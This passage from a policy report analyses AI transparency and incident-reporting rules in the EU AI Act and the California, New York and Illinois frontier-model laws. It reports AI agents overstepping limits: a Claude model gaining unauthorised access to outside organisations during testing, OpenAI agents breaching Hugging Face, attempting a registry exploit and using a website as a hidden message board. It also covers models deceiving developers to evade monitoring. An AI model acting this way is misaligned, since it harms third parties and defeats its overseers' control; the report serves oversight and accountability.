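The duties have applied since August 2025, but for the first year the Commission couldn't enforce them. The Next Web reports that Anthropic let the EU examine its Mythos model in June 2026 only after months of requests. Since 2 August, the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrective measures and fine companies up to 3% of annual turnover. It can fine a company for refusing a request for information or giving misleading answers, even if the company has broken no other rule. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* contains the detailed procedure, in force since 10 August, including how providers must give evaluators access to a model.

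The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*) that the Commission wanted to know how companies prevent people or AI from stealing their models. It also asked how much access outside evaluators get and how companies monitor use after release. Not every provider received these questions, because the Commission was already in close contact with some.

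By then, the Commission had two specific incidents to ask about. One was OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face. In the other, which Anthropic had disclosed, a Claude model reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Euronews report that the Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson who said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. As of 6 December, the Commission had announced no formal proceedings against either company.

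These cases have also tested incident reporting. OpenAI notified the AI Office of the Hugging Face breach but filed no report on a second case, which independent security researchers made public in September. The researchers said OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May and tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it couldn't confirm the attempted exploit. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* found a third unreported case, in which OpenAI's agents used a German-language website as an improvised message board.

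Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be reading "serious incident" narrowly. The Act allows a narrow reading because it defines a serious incident by its outcome: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. If an agent probes a server but does no damage, the incident may not qualify, however alarming the agent's behaviour. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. If the AI Office is supposed to learn about dangers before they cause serious harm, the definition is too narrow, because near misses are the incidents the Office most needs to hear about.

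### Does the Act cover a test that goes wrong?

Both companies were testing models when the breaches happened, and several lawyers argue that the Act's exemption for research and testing before release puts the incidents outside the Commission's authority. The Act's wording gives them a good case. As IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* points out, the Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used only for research before release. On this reading, no provider has Article 55 duties for an unreleased model.

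The other side can point to the exemption's limits. It doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and MLex (2026) notes that nobody knows how this applies to a model that escapes a supposedly contained test and affects real systems. An agent inside Hugging Face's servers was operating in real-world conditions, but its developer hadn't chosen to test it there. The exemption also ends at release, so it gives little protection to a company testing a model already on sale.

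Article 55 provides another argument, since it requires providers to assess risks that stem from a model's development. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model's life cycle begins with its main training run, and the duty to manage risk continues throughout. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This seems the more promising argument for a model the company later released, because the Commission could then examine how the company had managed the risks of building it. The argument is much weaker for a model that never reaches the market, and no court has ruled on either case.

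The AI Office has begun to prepare for closer oversight. Its Scientific Panel held a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which developers lost control of models. In November the Office sought experts for a workshop on embedded evaluations, in which outside assessors have continuing access to a developer's staff, models and records. Some lawmakers and legal experts are asking whether the Act should be amended to cover models that are still in testing.

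## What do California, New York and Illinois add for the largest developers?

California, New York and Illinois require frontier developers to publish more than the EU does, but to send less to officials. Governor Newsom signed the first of these laws, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), on 29 September 2025. It requires every developer of a frontier model to publish a short transparency report. A "large frontier developer", one whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million, must also publish a safety framework, summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, and tell the state about risks from models it uses internally. New York and Illinois copied most of this text and added to it.

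### The first step: every frontier developer

A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model that it intends to take past 10^26 operations, which may be months before the model exists. The count includes operations used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and other material changes. The 200-billion-parameter model in the earlier example took 2.4 × 10^25 operations to train. It would become a frontier model if its developer then used more than 7.6 × 10^25 operations on reinforcement learning.

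The transparency report is due before or when the developer releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. It has seven items:

- the developer's website
- a way for people to contact the developer
- the model's release date
- the languages it supports
- the kinds of output it produces, such as text or images
- its intended uses
- any general restrictions or conditions on its use

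An ordinary product page would contain most of this. None of the seven items concerns dangerous capabilities, tests or safeguards.

Frontier developers of every size must also report critical safety incidents. They must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or silence or punish safety staff who report dangers. But the law's penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, so a smaller one that skips its transparency report or conceals an incident breaks the law without risking a fine under it. The state would need to use another law to penalize it, as it probably would to enforce AB 2013.

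### The second step: large frontier developers

The $500 million test counts the gross revenue of the developer and its affiliates in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, that it controls, or that share its owner. A small AI laboratory owned by a large retailer would qualify once it trained a frontier model. A start-up whose revenue first passed $500 million in 2026 would qualify in January 2027.

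The company's safety framework must describe its approach to ten topics. The most important are how it assesses whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what safeguards it applies, and how it reviews that assessment and those safeguards before releasing the model or using it extensively in-house. The framework must also cover the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased parameters, the response to incidents, and the risk that a model used internally will get around the company's oversight. The remaining topics are technical standards, internal governance, and when the framework will change. The company must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons.

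SB 53 sets no standards for these thresholds or safeguards, but it requires the company to follow the framework it has written. If a company promises in its framework to test for help with biological weapons before every release, and skips the tests once, the attorney general can seek a fine even if the model turns out to be harmless. This makes published promises more reliable, but it also gives companies a reason to keep them vague, because vague promises are harder to breach.

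A large developer must add to each transparency report summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the extent to which third-party evaluators took part, and the other steps it took to follow its framework. A company that used no outside evaluators therefore has to disclose that, whereas the public may never learn it under the EU's code of practice.

The last addition is a confidential summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, which the company must send to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The word "any" suggests that a company with no assessment has nothing to send. But the company must explain in its framework how it assesses such risks, and it must follow that framework.

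### What counts as a catastrophe

All these summaries depend on the definition of catastrophic risk. Besides the threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, it has several conditions. The risk must be foreseeable and material, and it must come from the developer's work on a frontier model, or its storage, use or release of one. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

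- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or acts in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

Two of these conditions exclude much serious harm. Suppose criminals use a model to defraud 20,000 people of $60,000 each. The losses total $1.2 billion, but if the frauds are separate, no single incident reaches the threshold. If a gang directs a model through a cyberattack step by step, the attack probably falls outside the definition because a human is overseeing it, however much damage it does. Companies may well assess such dangers anyway, but SB 53 doesn't require them to.

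The definition also excludes risks from information that the public could already find in much the same form outside a foundation model's output. This is the idea of marginal risk that Bommasani and colleagues recommended to policymakers. Lawful federal government activity and a fall in a company's share price don't count either.

### Critical safety incidents

A frontier developer of any size must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. There are four kinds of incident:

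- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's parameters, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

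Only the deception category can apply before anyone has suffered harm. If spies copied the parameters of a company's best model and nobody was hurt, SB 53 would not require the company to report the theft. A signatory to the EU's code would have to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. SB 53's narrow wording has already led to a dispute about whether companies had to report the incidents of 2026.

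An incident report can be brief, giving the date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use. Members of the public can file reports too, but the Office has to review only those from developers. Public-records law doesn't apply to any of the developers' reports. Instead, from 1 January 2027 the Office must give the governor and Legislature an anonymised, combined account each year. There are so few frontier developers that an account detailed enough to be useful may make it easy to guess which company it describes.

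### Whistleblowers, fines and the yearly review

SB 53 also gives the state a way to get information without the company's cooperation. Its whistleblower rules protect employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with power to investigate, but the rules don't cover reports to the press. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger because of a catastrophic risk. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

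California's whistleblower protections cover more models than the reporting duties do. Their definition of catastrophic risk applies to foundation models in general, so an employee of a frontier developer can report a danger from a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. An employee who sues over being punished for a report must show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. Large frontier developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to each person who uses it, and share the reports every quarter with officers and directors who are not accused of wrongdoing.

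California can fine a large frontier developer up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the attorney general can sue for the fine. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, that maximum is 0.2% of revenue, compared with at least 3% in the EU. A single Californian fine is unlikely to deter a large developer, though a public lawsuit over a false safety claim might.

By 1 January 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It must consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will cover it, and whether outsiders can verify that the company is covered. The Department can't change the definitions itself. In SB 53, the California Legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or less advanced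 models, may one day pose catastrophic risks and require more legislation. A new bill, AB 1, would amend the law.

### New York: a register and a faster clock

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the Act's frameworks and transparency reports as identical to California's. They cover the same topics, but the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026) requires companies to describe "in detail" how they "handle" each one, while California's SB 53 requires them to describe how they "approach" it. New York could use this slight difference in wording to object to a framework that is mostly generalities.

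The main addition is New York's disclosure register. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement gives the company's names, addresses and three contacts. A privately held company must also list everyone who owns at least 5% of it or has done so in the past five years, while a publicly traded company lists only holders of 50% or more. Every large frontier developer must renew its statement every two years, or sooner if something material changes, and pay a share of the cost of running the scheme.

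The statute requires developers to file the statement but doesn't require the state to approve it, so this is not a licence. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a full year, plus any unpaid charges. The state must publish a list of the companies that have filed. California has no such list, and none of the three statutes expressly requires a developer to disclose its training compute. Californian officials may therefore have to guess whether a company that publishes nothing is breaking the law or isn't covered by it.

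New York also shortens the deadline for incident reports to 72 hours. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, so it can't wait for a full investigation before reporting. The categories of incident are the same as California's.

The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which contains the full text of the amended law, puts a new office in charge, inside the department that supervises banks and insurers. This office can write rules and may consider requiring more reports or publications, including follow-up information after an incident, so New York can extend its second tier without going back to the legislature. In California, the only regulations that SB 53 expressly authorises concern equivalent federal rules on incident reporting. The New York office must also agree before a company can send its internal-use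 summaries on a schedule other than every three months. Unlike California's law, the RAISE Act has no whistleblower section.

New York's AI oversight office is new and small. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported its first full-time hire in September, a little over three months before the law takes effect. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that registration has since opened and that Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated enforcement unit on 17 November. A proposed second RAISE Act would add independent audits by state-licensed auditors, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026).

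### Illinois: yearly audits

Illinois has enacted an audit requirement that has no counterpart in California or New York, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The bill, SB 315, passed the state Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

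The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* takes effect in two stages. From 1 January 2027, it requires transparency reports, incident reports within 72 hours, and registration much like New York's but renewed every year. Incident reports go to the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general. The duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor begin on 1 January 2028. A company that becomes a large frontier developer later has 90 days before the audit duty applies.

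Each year, the company must hire a third-party auditor with expertise in frontier model safety. The auditor and the company may not have a financial interest in each other, and the payment can't depend on the result. The auditor gets access to whatever it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the company has published, though the company may make it read documents on site and forbid it to take notes. The audit report must state whether the company has substantially complied, describe any material deviations, and assess the company's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The state also receives the redacted copy.

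The auditor checks whether a company complies with the duties on frameworks, transparency reports, internal-use summaries and truthful statements, not whether its models are safe. A company with weak thresholds could follow them and get a clean report. The audit should be better at catching a company that announces strong safeguards and doesn't use them, which outsiders can rarely detect from published documents. The audit doesn't cover the separate duty to report incidents, except where the company's framework says how it will handle them.

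Illinois also requires the risk summaries in each transparency report to be machine-readable, so that researchers can compare companies without copying figures out of system cards by hand. Its whistleblower rules resemble California's.

### The three laws side by side

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
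| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with additional duties if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state | The same as California |
| What every frontier developer tells the public | Transparency report, by release | The same | The same |
| What large developers also tell the public | Safety framework, with material changes published within 30 days; risk summaries, by release | The same | The same, with machine-readable summaries; audit summary and redacted report, within 30 days of receipt |
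| What large developers tell the state | Summaries of risk from internal use, to the Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months | The same summaries, to an office in the Department of Financial Services; registration, at least every two years | The same summaries, to the emergency management agency; registration, at least yearly; redacted audit report, also to the attorney general |
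| Critical safety incidents, from every frontier developer | To the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days | To the new office within 72 hours | To the emergency management agency and attorney general within 72 hours |
| Imminent danger to life | To an appropriate authority within 24 hours | The same | The same |
| Maximum fine, for large developers only | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one; $1,000 a day for not registering | The same as New York |

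Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a common state model in these laws, while Levi and colleagues describe an emerging patchwork. There is support for both views, because the laws use similar definitions but require different paperwork. Suppose a company with a model in use in all three states recognises a critical safety incident at 9 a.m. on Monday 4 January 2027. Its reports to New York and Illinois are due by 9 a.m. on Thursday, and its report to California is due by 19 January. Since the company has to write a report by Thursday anyway, in practice it will work to the shortest deadline for all three states.

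A federal law could replace some of this reporting. California and New York may each let companies follow an equivalent or stricter federal incident-reporting rule instead of the state's own. New York would still require copies of the federal reports, while California could stop receiving incident reports. Illinois would accept a federal substitute for its whole law, but only if it also required independent audits.

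### What would be missing without the second tier?

Suppose a start-up with $80 million in revenue trains a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations. Before release, its staff find that the model gives expert-level help with making a dangerous pathogen. The start-up can publish its seven required items, including the languages the model supports, without mentioning this finding. It is not allowed to lie about the risk, but leaving it out probably doesn't count as a false statement. Nobody has been hurt and the model has deceived no one, so there is no critical safety incident to report. Unless an employee goes to the attorney general, the public and the state may never find out.

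If the start-up's revenue were $600 million, it would have to publish a summary of the assessment and its result, subject to redactions for public safety and trade secrets. Readers could compare the result with the level at which the company promised to act in its framework, and see how much outsiders were involved in the testing. If the company had recently loosened its framework, they could also read its reasons. The first tier alone would not give the public any of this information.

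The state would lose its regular information about unreleased models. Under the first tier, it learns of internal use only if something goes wrong that meets the narrow definition of an incident. The quarterly summaries are meant to arrive earlier, while a company is still deciding how widely its staff should use a model. New York and Illinois would also lose their registers, and Illinois would lose its audits.

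Leading developers already published some of this voluntarily, but the California Legislature found that not all developers reported consistently or in enough detail. For a company that already publishes a thorough system card, the second tier mostly adds the confidential summaries and the risk of a fine for breaking its own rules. It adds much more for a large developer that would otherwise publish little.

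## What additional information would be useful, and for which decisions?

A disclosure is useful if it helps somebody make a better decision. For example, Los Angeles County requires restaurants to post a hygiene grade in the window. Customers understand the grade and can eat elsewhere, and the restaurants seem to have become cleaner as a result. *Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) analysed eighteen disclosure policies and found that the information was often incomplete, incomprehensible or irrelevant to the people meant to use it.

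*Targeting Transparency* (Weil, Graham and Fung, 2013) says successful disclosure policies follow an "action cycle". Users notice the information, understand it and use it in a decision, and the company then notices what they did and improves. A few chemical manufacturers, however, cut their toxic pollution once they had to report it, before the public had reacted. The response can also be harmful. Hospitals that must report only some aspects of patient safety may neglect the others, or discourage high-risk patients from coming. An AI company that had to report only its biology tests might likewise put less work into its cybersecurity tests.

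### Does mandated disclosure work?

*The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (Ben-Shahar and Schneider, 2010) surveyed research on loans, medical consent, contracts and other fields, and concluded that mandated disclosure regularly fails. It works only if legislators choose the right facts, companies present them well, and people read, understand and use them, which most people don't want to do. Each new form also competes with all the others for people's attention. *More Than You Wanted to Know* (Ben-Shahar, 2014) describes a much clearer mortgage form designed by an American regulator, which scored well in the regulator's tests. But it was only one of at least 50 forms that borrowers get when they complete a mortgage.

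That criticism applies to ordinary chatbot users, few of whom will read a whole system card. It is weaker when the reader is an official who assesses a dozen companies. Ben-Shahar and Schneider accept that people become expert at decisions they make regularly. *Disclosure as Distribution* notes that they also accept that disclosure can work where some readers are sophisticated, as in securities markets. In The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure*, the legal scholar Eric Orts offers a closer parallel to frontier AI. Large American financial institutions must report to the Federal Reserve, which has expert staff and the power to act, though Orts calls this policy only potentially successful.

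Ben-Shahar and Schneider also argue that experts such as consumer watchdogs can get the information they need without a mandate, often by testing products themselves. This works for toasters and for some facts about AI. Anyone can try to jailbreak a public chatbot, and people have extracted and published companies' system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a user's first message. But a mandate is most valuable for facts that outsiders can't learn from the public product, such as how the model performs without its safeguards, at what point the company would delay a release, and how well it protects the model's parameters.

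Disclosure can have problems even when experts read it. Weil and colleagues warn that it is a poor tool when nobody agrees on how to measure a risk, or when the responsible agency lacks the capacity to oversee the system. Both problems apply to frontier AI. Ben-Shahar and Schneider also warn that disclosure can displace better regulation. In *TMI?*, a review of their later book, Bubb agrees with much of the criticism but rejects a general presumption against disclosure, and recommends finding out which disclosures work.

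### Six kinds of information

Bommasani and colleagues list safety practices, security and pre-release testing among the subjects that outsiders know too little about. The table breaks these down into more specific items and adds intended behaviour and known failures.

| Information | Main users | Decision | Least detail that suffices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results of dangerous-capability tests | Regulators and outside evaluators | Whether the model needs more testing or stronger safeguards | Score and uncertainty, version tested, effort made, a human comparison, and the score that would have changed the conclusion |
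| Safety thresholds | Regulators and auditors | Whether the company has kept its promises | A measurable trigger, the action it requires, and who decides |
| Safeguards | Regulators and firms building on the model | Whether to accept the remaining risk or add protection | What each safeguard should stop, who attacked it, with what access and time, and how often they succeeded |
| Protection of parameters | Government security specialists | Whether the company can safely hold such a capable model | The kind of attacker it can resist, and whether an outsider has tested this |
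| Intended behaviour | Regulators, business customers and parents | Whether the safeguards suit the risks, and which model to use | Rules that affect serious risks, which rule wins in a conflict, and evidence that the model follows them |
| Known failures | Other developers, regulators and customers | Whether to fix a similar flaw, investigate, or stop using the model | What happened, how serious it was, the cause, and the remedy |

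### One biology test, reported twice

Suppose a company writes in its model report: "The model scored 47% on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, below the level of human experts." Readers can't tell from this who the experts were, how hard the company tried to get a high score, or what score would have worried the company. California sets no standard for how detailed a summary of test results must be, so a company could try to comply with a sentence like this.

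*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities. Its 28 criteria cover the threat a test relates to, how the testers built and graded the test, how they ran the model, how the model and humans scored, and what the company concluded. A model report earns a full point, half a point or nothing on each criterion. The paper includes invented sample texts, and figures from these can illustrate the details that could accompany the 47% result.

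In the fuller version, the test has 48 questions, each with about six laboratory steps to check for errors. The company prints one question and answer, with the dangerous parts removed, and says how typical it is. Fifteen biologists with PhDs took the test and averaged 62%. They had eight hours, internet access without AI help, and bonuses for high scores. Before testing the model, the company told an outside body that a score below 60% would be strong evidence that the model lacked expert-level troubleshooting skills, and that a score of 60% or more would call for further testing. Six researchers then spent eight weeks trying to get the model to perform as well as it could (elicitation).

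| How the company ran the model | Average score (95% confidence interval) | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard set-up | 47.3% (42.1% to 52.5%) | 68.8% |
| With additional scaffolding | 52.6% (47.9% to 57.3%) | 71.2% |
| With additional scaffolding, more computing time, and the best of five answers | 63.7% (58.9% to 68.5%) | 81.9% |

The original sentence was accurate but misleading, because it gave only the result from the standard set-up. With more effort, the model averaged 63.7%, so by the company's own rule the test can't rule out the dangerous skill. The test also doesn't show that the model is better than the experts. The confidence interval of 58.9% to 68.5% includes the experts' average, which is itself uncertain because only 15 people took the test. A regulator who saw only the original sentence would have little reason to question the release. With the full results, the regulator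 could ask for more tests and, in the meantime, stronger safeguards.

The details also let a reader argue that the 63.7% figure overstates the risk. Picking the best of five answers requires recognising a good one, which a novice without an answer key may not be able to do. The company also admits in the sample text that about 30% of the questions concern techniques that most misuse wouldn't require.

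A reader also needs to know whether safeguards were active during the test. If the model refused a third of the questions, a low score might reflect those refusals rather than a lack of knowledge, and a user who got past the safeguards could learn more than the score implies. Testing a version without safeguards helps, but that version doesn't always score higher. McCaslin and colleagues note that OpenAI's o1 did better with its safeguards on two chemical and biological tests. If another AI model graded the answers, the report should state whether human experts checked a sample, because automated graders have tended to favour models from their own family.

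These details take little effort to report once a company has run a careful test. McCaslin and colleagues found that many of the criteria need only a few sentences. According to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), several developers already give many such details to outside bodies, including national AI safety institutes. McCaslin and colleagues would let a company share sensitive details privately with an independent body and publish a statement from that body instead.

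STREAM grades how well a company reports a test, so a thorough report of a bad test can earn full marks, but it also lets readers see that the test is bad. The first version covers only question-and-answer tests and similar benchmarks. Studies in which novices attempt a task with and without AI help can give more direct evidence of danger, but McCaslin and colleagues offer only preliminary guidance on reporting them.

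### Thresholds that outsiders can check

A good safety framework lets an outsider with the test results work out what the company must do next. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that every policy in its original 2024 study used capability thresholds, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon. These thresholds are of little use if nobody can tell when a model has crossed them.

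*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) borrows a method from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company first states the greatest risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity of harm. It then pairs measurable signs of danger with measurable levels of protection. If a model reaches a danger level, the company must have the matching protection in place or pause. Many companies instead write that they "may consider" a step or will act "as appropriate", which makes it hard to predict their decisions or to tell later whether they broke a commitment. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* found that even updated frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds and don't make clear who decides.

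One of the STREAM sample texts shows what a checkable threshold could look like. The imaginary company will move its model to a higher risk tier if at least three of these five things happen:

- The model beats the average human expert on two or more chemical or biological benchmarks.
- It raises novices' performance by at least 30 percentage points.
- Testers get past its safeguards in at least 40% of attempts.
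- Internal testing finds a "major" increase in threat in four or more scenarios.
- More than half of an expert panel thinks the model needs the next level of safeguards.

An auditor could check the first three against the test results. The other two depend on judgement, but the auditor could still ask for the panel's votes and the reasons for calling an increase "major". Firms that build products on the model could use the same information to judge how likely the company is to restrict or withdraw it.

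The main objection to precise thresholds is that they go out of date. Anthropic argued in its 2025 proposal that evaluation methods can become outdated within months, and Stelling and colleagues accept that some discretion may be sensible while the science is uncertain. A company can keep that discretion if it publishes each change with its reasons, as California requires for material changes. Without a record of changes, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible update from a weaker promise. Stelling and colleagues also criticise companies that measure risk relative to their competitors, since the whole industry could then lower its standards together.

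STREAM includes two other short items. One is how long the safety team had to consider the results before release, which for some past releases was only hours or days. The other is a forecast of when a later model might cross the next threshold, which could give health and security agencies time to tighten controls on laboratory supplies.

### Safeguards and stolen parameters

If a company says only that it filters dangerous answers, readers can't tell how well the filter works. In a STREAM sample text, a company says its staff spent 240 hours over six weeks developing attacks on its safeguards. They produced 47 jailbreaking techniques, 39 ways around the content filters, and three ways to recover knowledge the company had tried to remove from the model. These figures show considerable effort, but a reader deciding whether to rely on the safeguards also needs to know how often the attacks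 worked. A firm building a chemistry tutor might add its own filter if one attack in five succeeded.

When outsiders test a model, the company should report how much access and time they had along with their conclusion. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that external evaluators often get little time and limited access to the model and to information. If outside experts had only two days and could use only the public version, their finding no serious weakness is weak evidence that none exists.

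Someone who steals a model's parameters can run the model without the safeguards in the company's online service. Stelling and colleagues use the term containment measures for defences against theft and against a model copying itself out of the company's systems. Information about these measures is mainly for government security specialists, who can judge whether the defences suit the model's capabilities. They need to know, for example, whether the company expects to stop a criminal gang but not a foreign intelligence service, at what capability level it will strengthen its defences, and whether an independent team has tried to break in. The public needs only a general account, since details could help thieves.

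### Intended behaviour and known failures

Some developers publish a model specification, or model spec, which describes how they want a model to behave. OpenAI says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it wants users, developers, researchers, policymakers and the public to be able to read its spec. These readers have different decisions to make. A parent may want to know how a chatbot is meant to talk to children, and can choose another one if they dislike the answer. A regulator needs to know whether the intended behaviour would limit severe risks.

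Signatories to the EU's code of practice must include four things in their model reports: the principles a model should follow, how it should prioritise principles and instructions, the topics on which it should refuse, and the system prompt. The code doesn't specify how detailed these must be. In *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a brief for the research organisation GovAI, Chan (2026) argues that the requirement exists to help the AI Office judge whether a company's safeguards are appropriate. On this reading, which doesn't bind the Office, a company must include every detail that could significantly affect systemic risk and can leave out the rest.

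A rule against helping people obtain chemical weapons doesn't settle whether the model may explain how such weapons work in general, but one more clause would. Chan counts more than 800 possible conflicts between pairs of principles in OpenAI's spec. Describing them all would be a huge task, so Chan would require developers to describe only those that matter for severe risks, such as a conflict between being honest and withholding dangerous information.

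Chan would also require the company to disclose the system prompt for each of its own products that use the model, because these prompts can differ. The prompt for xAI's Grok 4 chat product included an instruction to take a non-partisan view when users tried to force a partisan answer to a political question, but the prompt for outside developers didn't. If the AI Office suspects a company has left something out of its spec, it can look for clues in the company's advertising, its other tests, or system prompts that outsiders have extracted.

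A spec describes only what the developer intends, and a company could rewrite it in response to criticism without changing the model. Chan's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* therefore proposes that companies test each behaviour and publish the results, or explain why they haven't tested it. They should also keep reporting after release, because very long conversations can weaken safeguards that worked in short tests.

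Chan acknowledges several limits to this. A model that follows its spec 98% of the time isn't necessarily better than one that does so 95% of the time, especially if the companies used different tests. Pressure to publish high scores could also lead companies to write vaguer specs. And a company that had trained its model to be secretly loyal to someone would be unlikely to disclose that in the spec. Specs are therefore better for finding mistakes and broken promises than for exposing deliberate deception.

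When a model seriously departs from its spec, Chan wants the developer to describe what happened, how severe it was, how the company investigated, what it fixed, and what it changed to prevent a repeat. In July 2025, for example, Grok made frequent antisemitic comments after an unauthorised change to its system prompt. Another developer could use a good account of that failure to check who can change its own prompts. Regulators and customers also need to know whether a failure is isolated, so Chan suggests collecting the accounts in one place, perhaps with each linked to the specified behaviour that the model violated.

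On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had accessed outside computer systems without authorisation. It later published some of the changes it had made and said it planned to work with METR on an independent review. Its own in-depth analysis was still under way. Customers could use the list of changes straight away, but they would also need the analysis to judge whether the changes addressed the cause.

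### Anthropic's proposal and GovAI's brief

Anthropic's July 2025 proposal centred on two public documents. The first was a "secure development framework", in which a company would explain how it assesses and reduces unreasonable risks, including risks from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and from models acting autonomously against their developers' intentions. The company would also certify that it was following the framework. The second was a system card summarising the company's test procedures, results and safeguards, which the company would publish at release and update after substantial revisions. Companies could redact sensitive material from both. Lying about compliance with the framework would be illegal, so that existing whistleblower protections would cover employees who reported it.

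Anthropic's proposal therefore covers capability tests, safeguards and the company's general approach to risk. Its list of minimum standards has no separate item for intended behaviour, known failures or the protection of parameters. Chan's brief covers intended behaviour in much more depth. It interprets an existing commitment to inform the AI Office, whereas Anthropic was proposing new duties to inform the public. A company could submit everything Chan asks for and still reveal little about how it tested its model for dangerous biological skills.

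They also differ on how much detail to require. Anthropic wanted flexible, lightweight requirements that could change as the science improved, and its proposal didn't specify how fully a system card must describe test methods. A company might satisfy it with the sentence about the 47% score and a short description of the test. Chan starts from the regulator's decision and works back to the detail needed to make it, which gives the AI Office grounds to reject an incomplete document even when the code sets no fixed format. By the same reasoning, the biology report would have to include the 63.7% result, because it could change a regulator's decision.

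## What should be disclosed about models used inside the company?

Suppose a Californian frontier developer finishes training a model on 1 February 2027, and its engineers start using it that day to write training code, filter data and run experiments for the next model. The company publishes its transparency report when it releases the first model on 1 August, six months after that work began. If the company never released the first model, it would not have to publish a transparency report for it.

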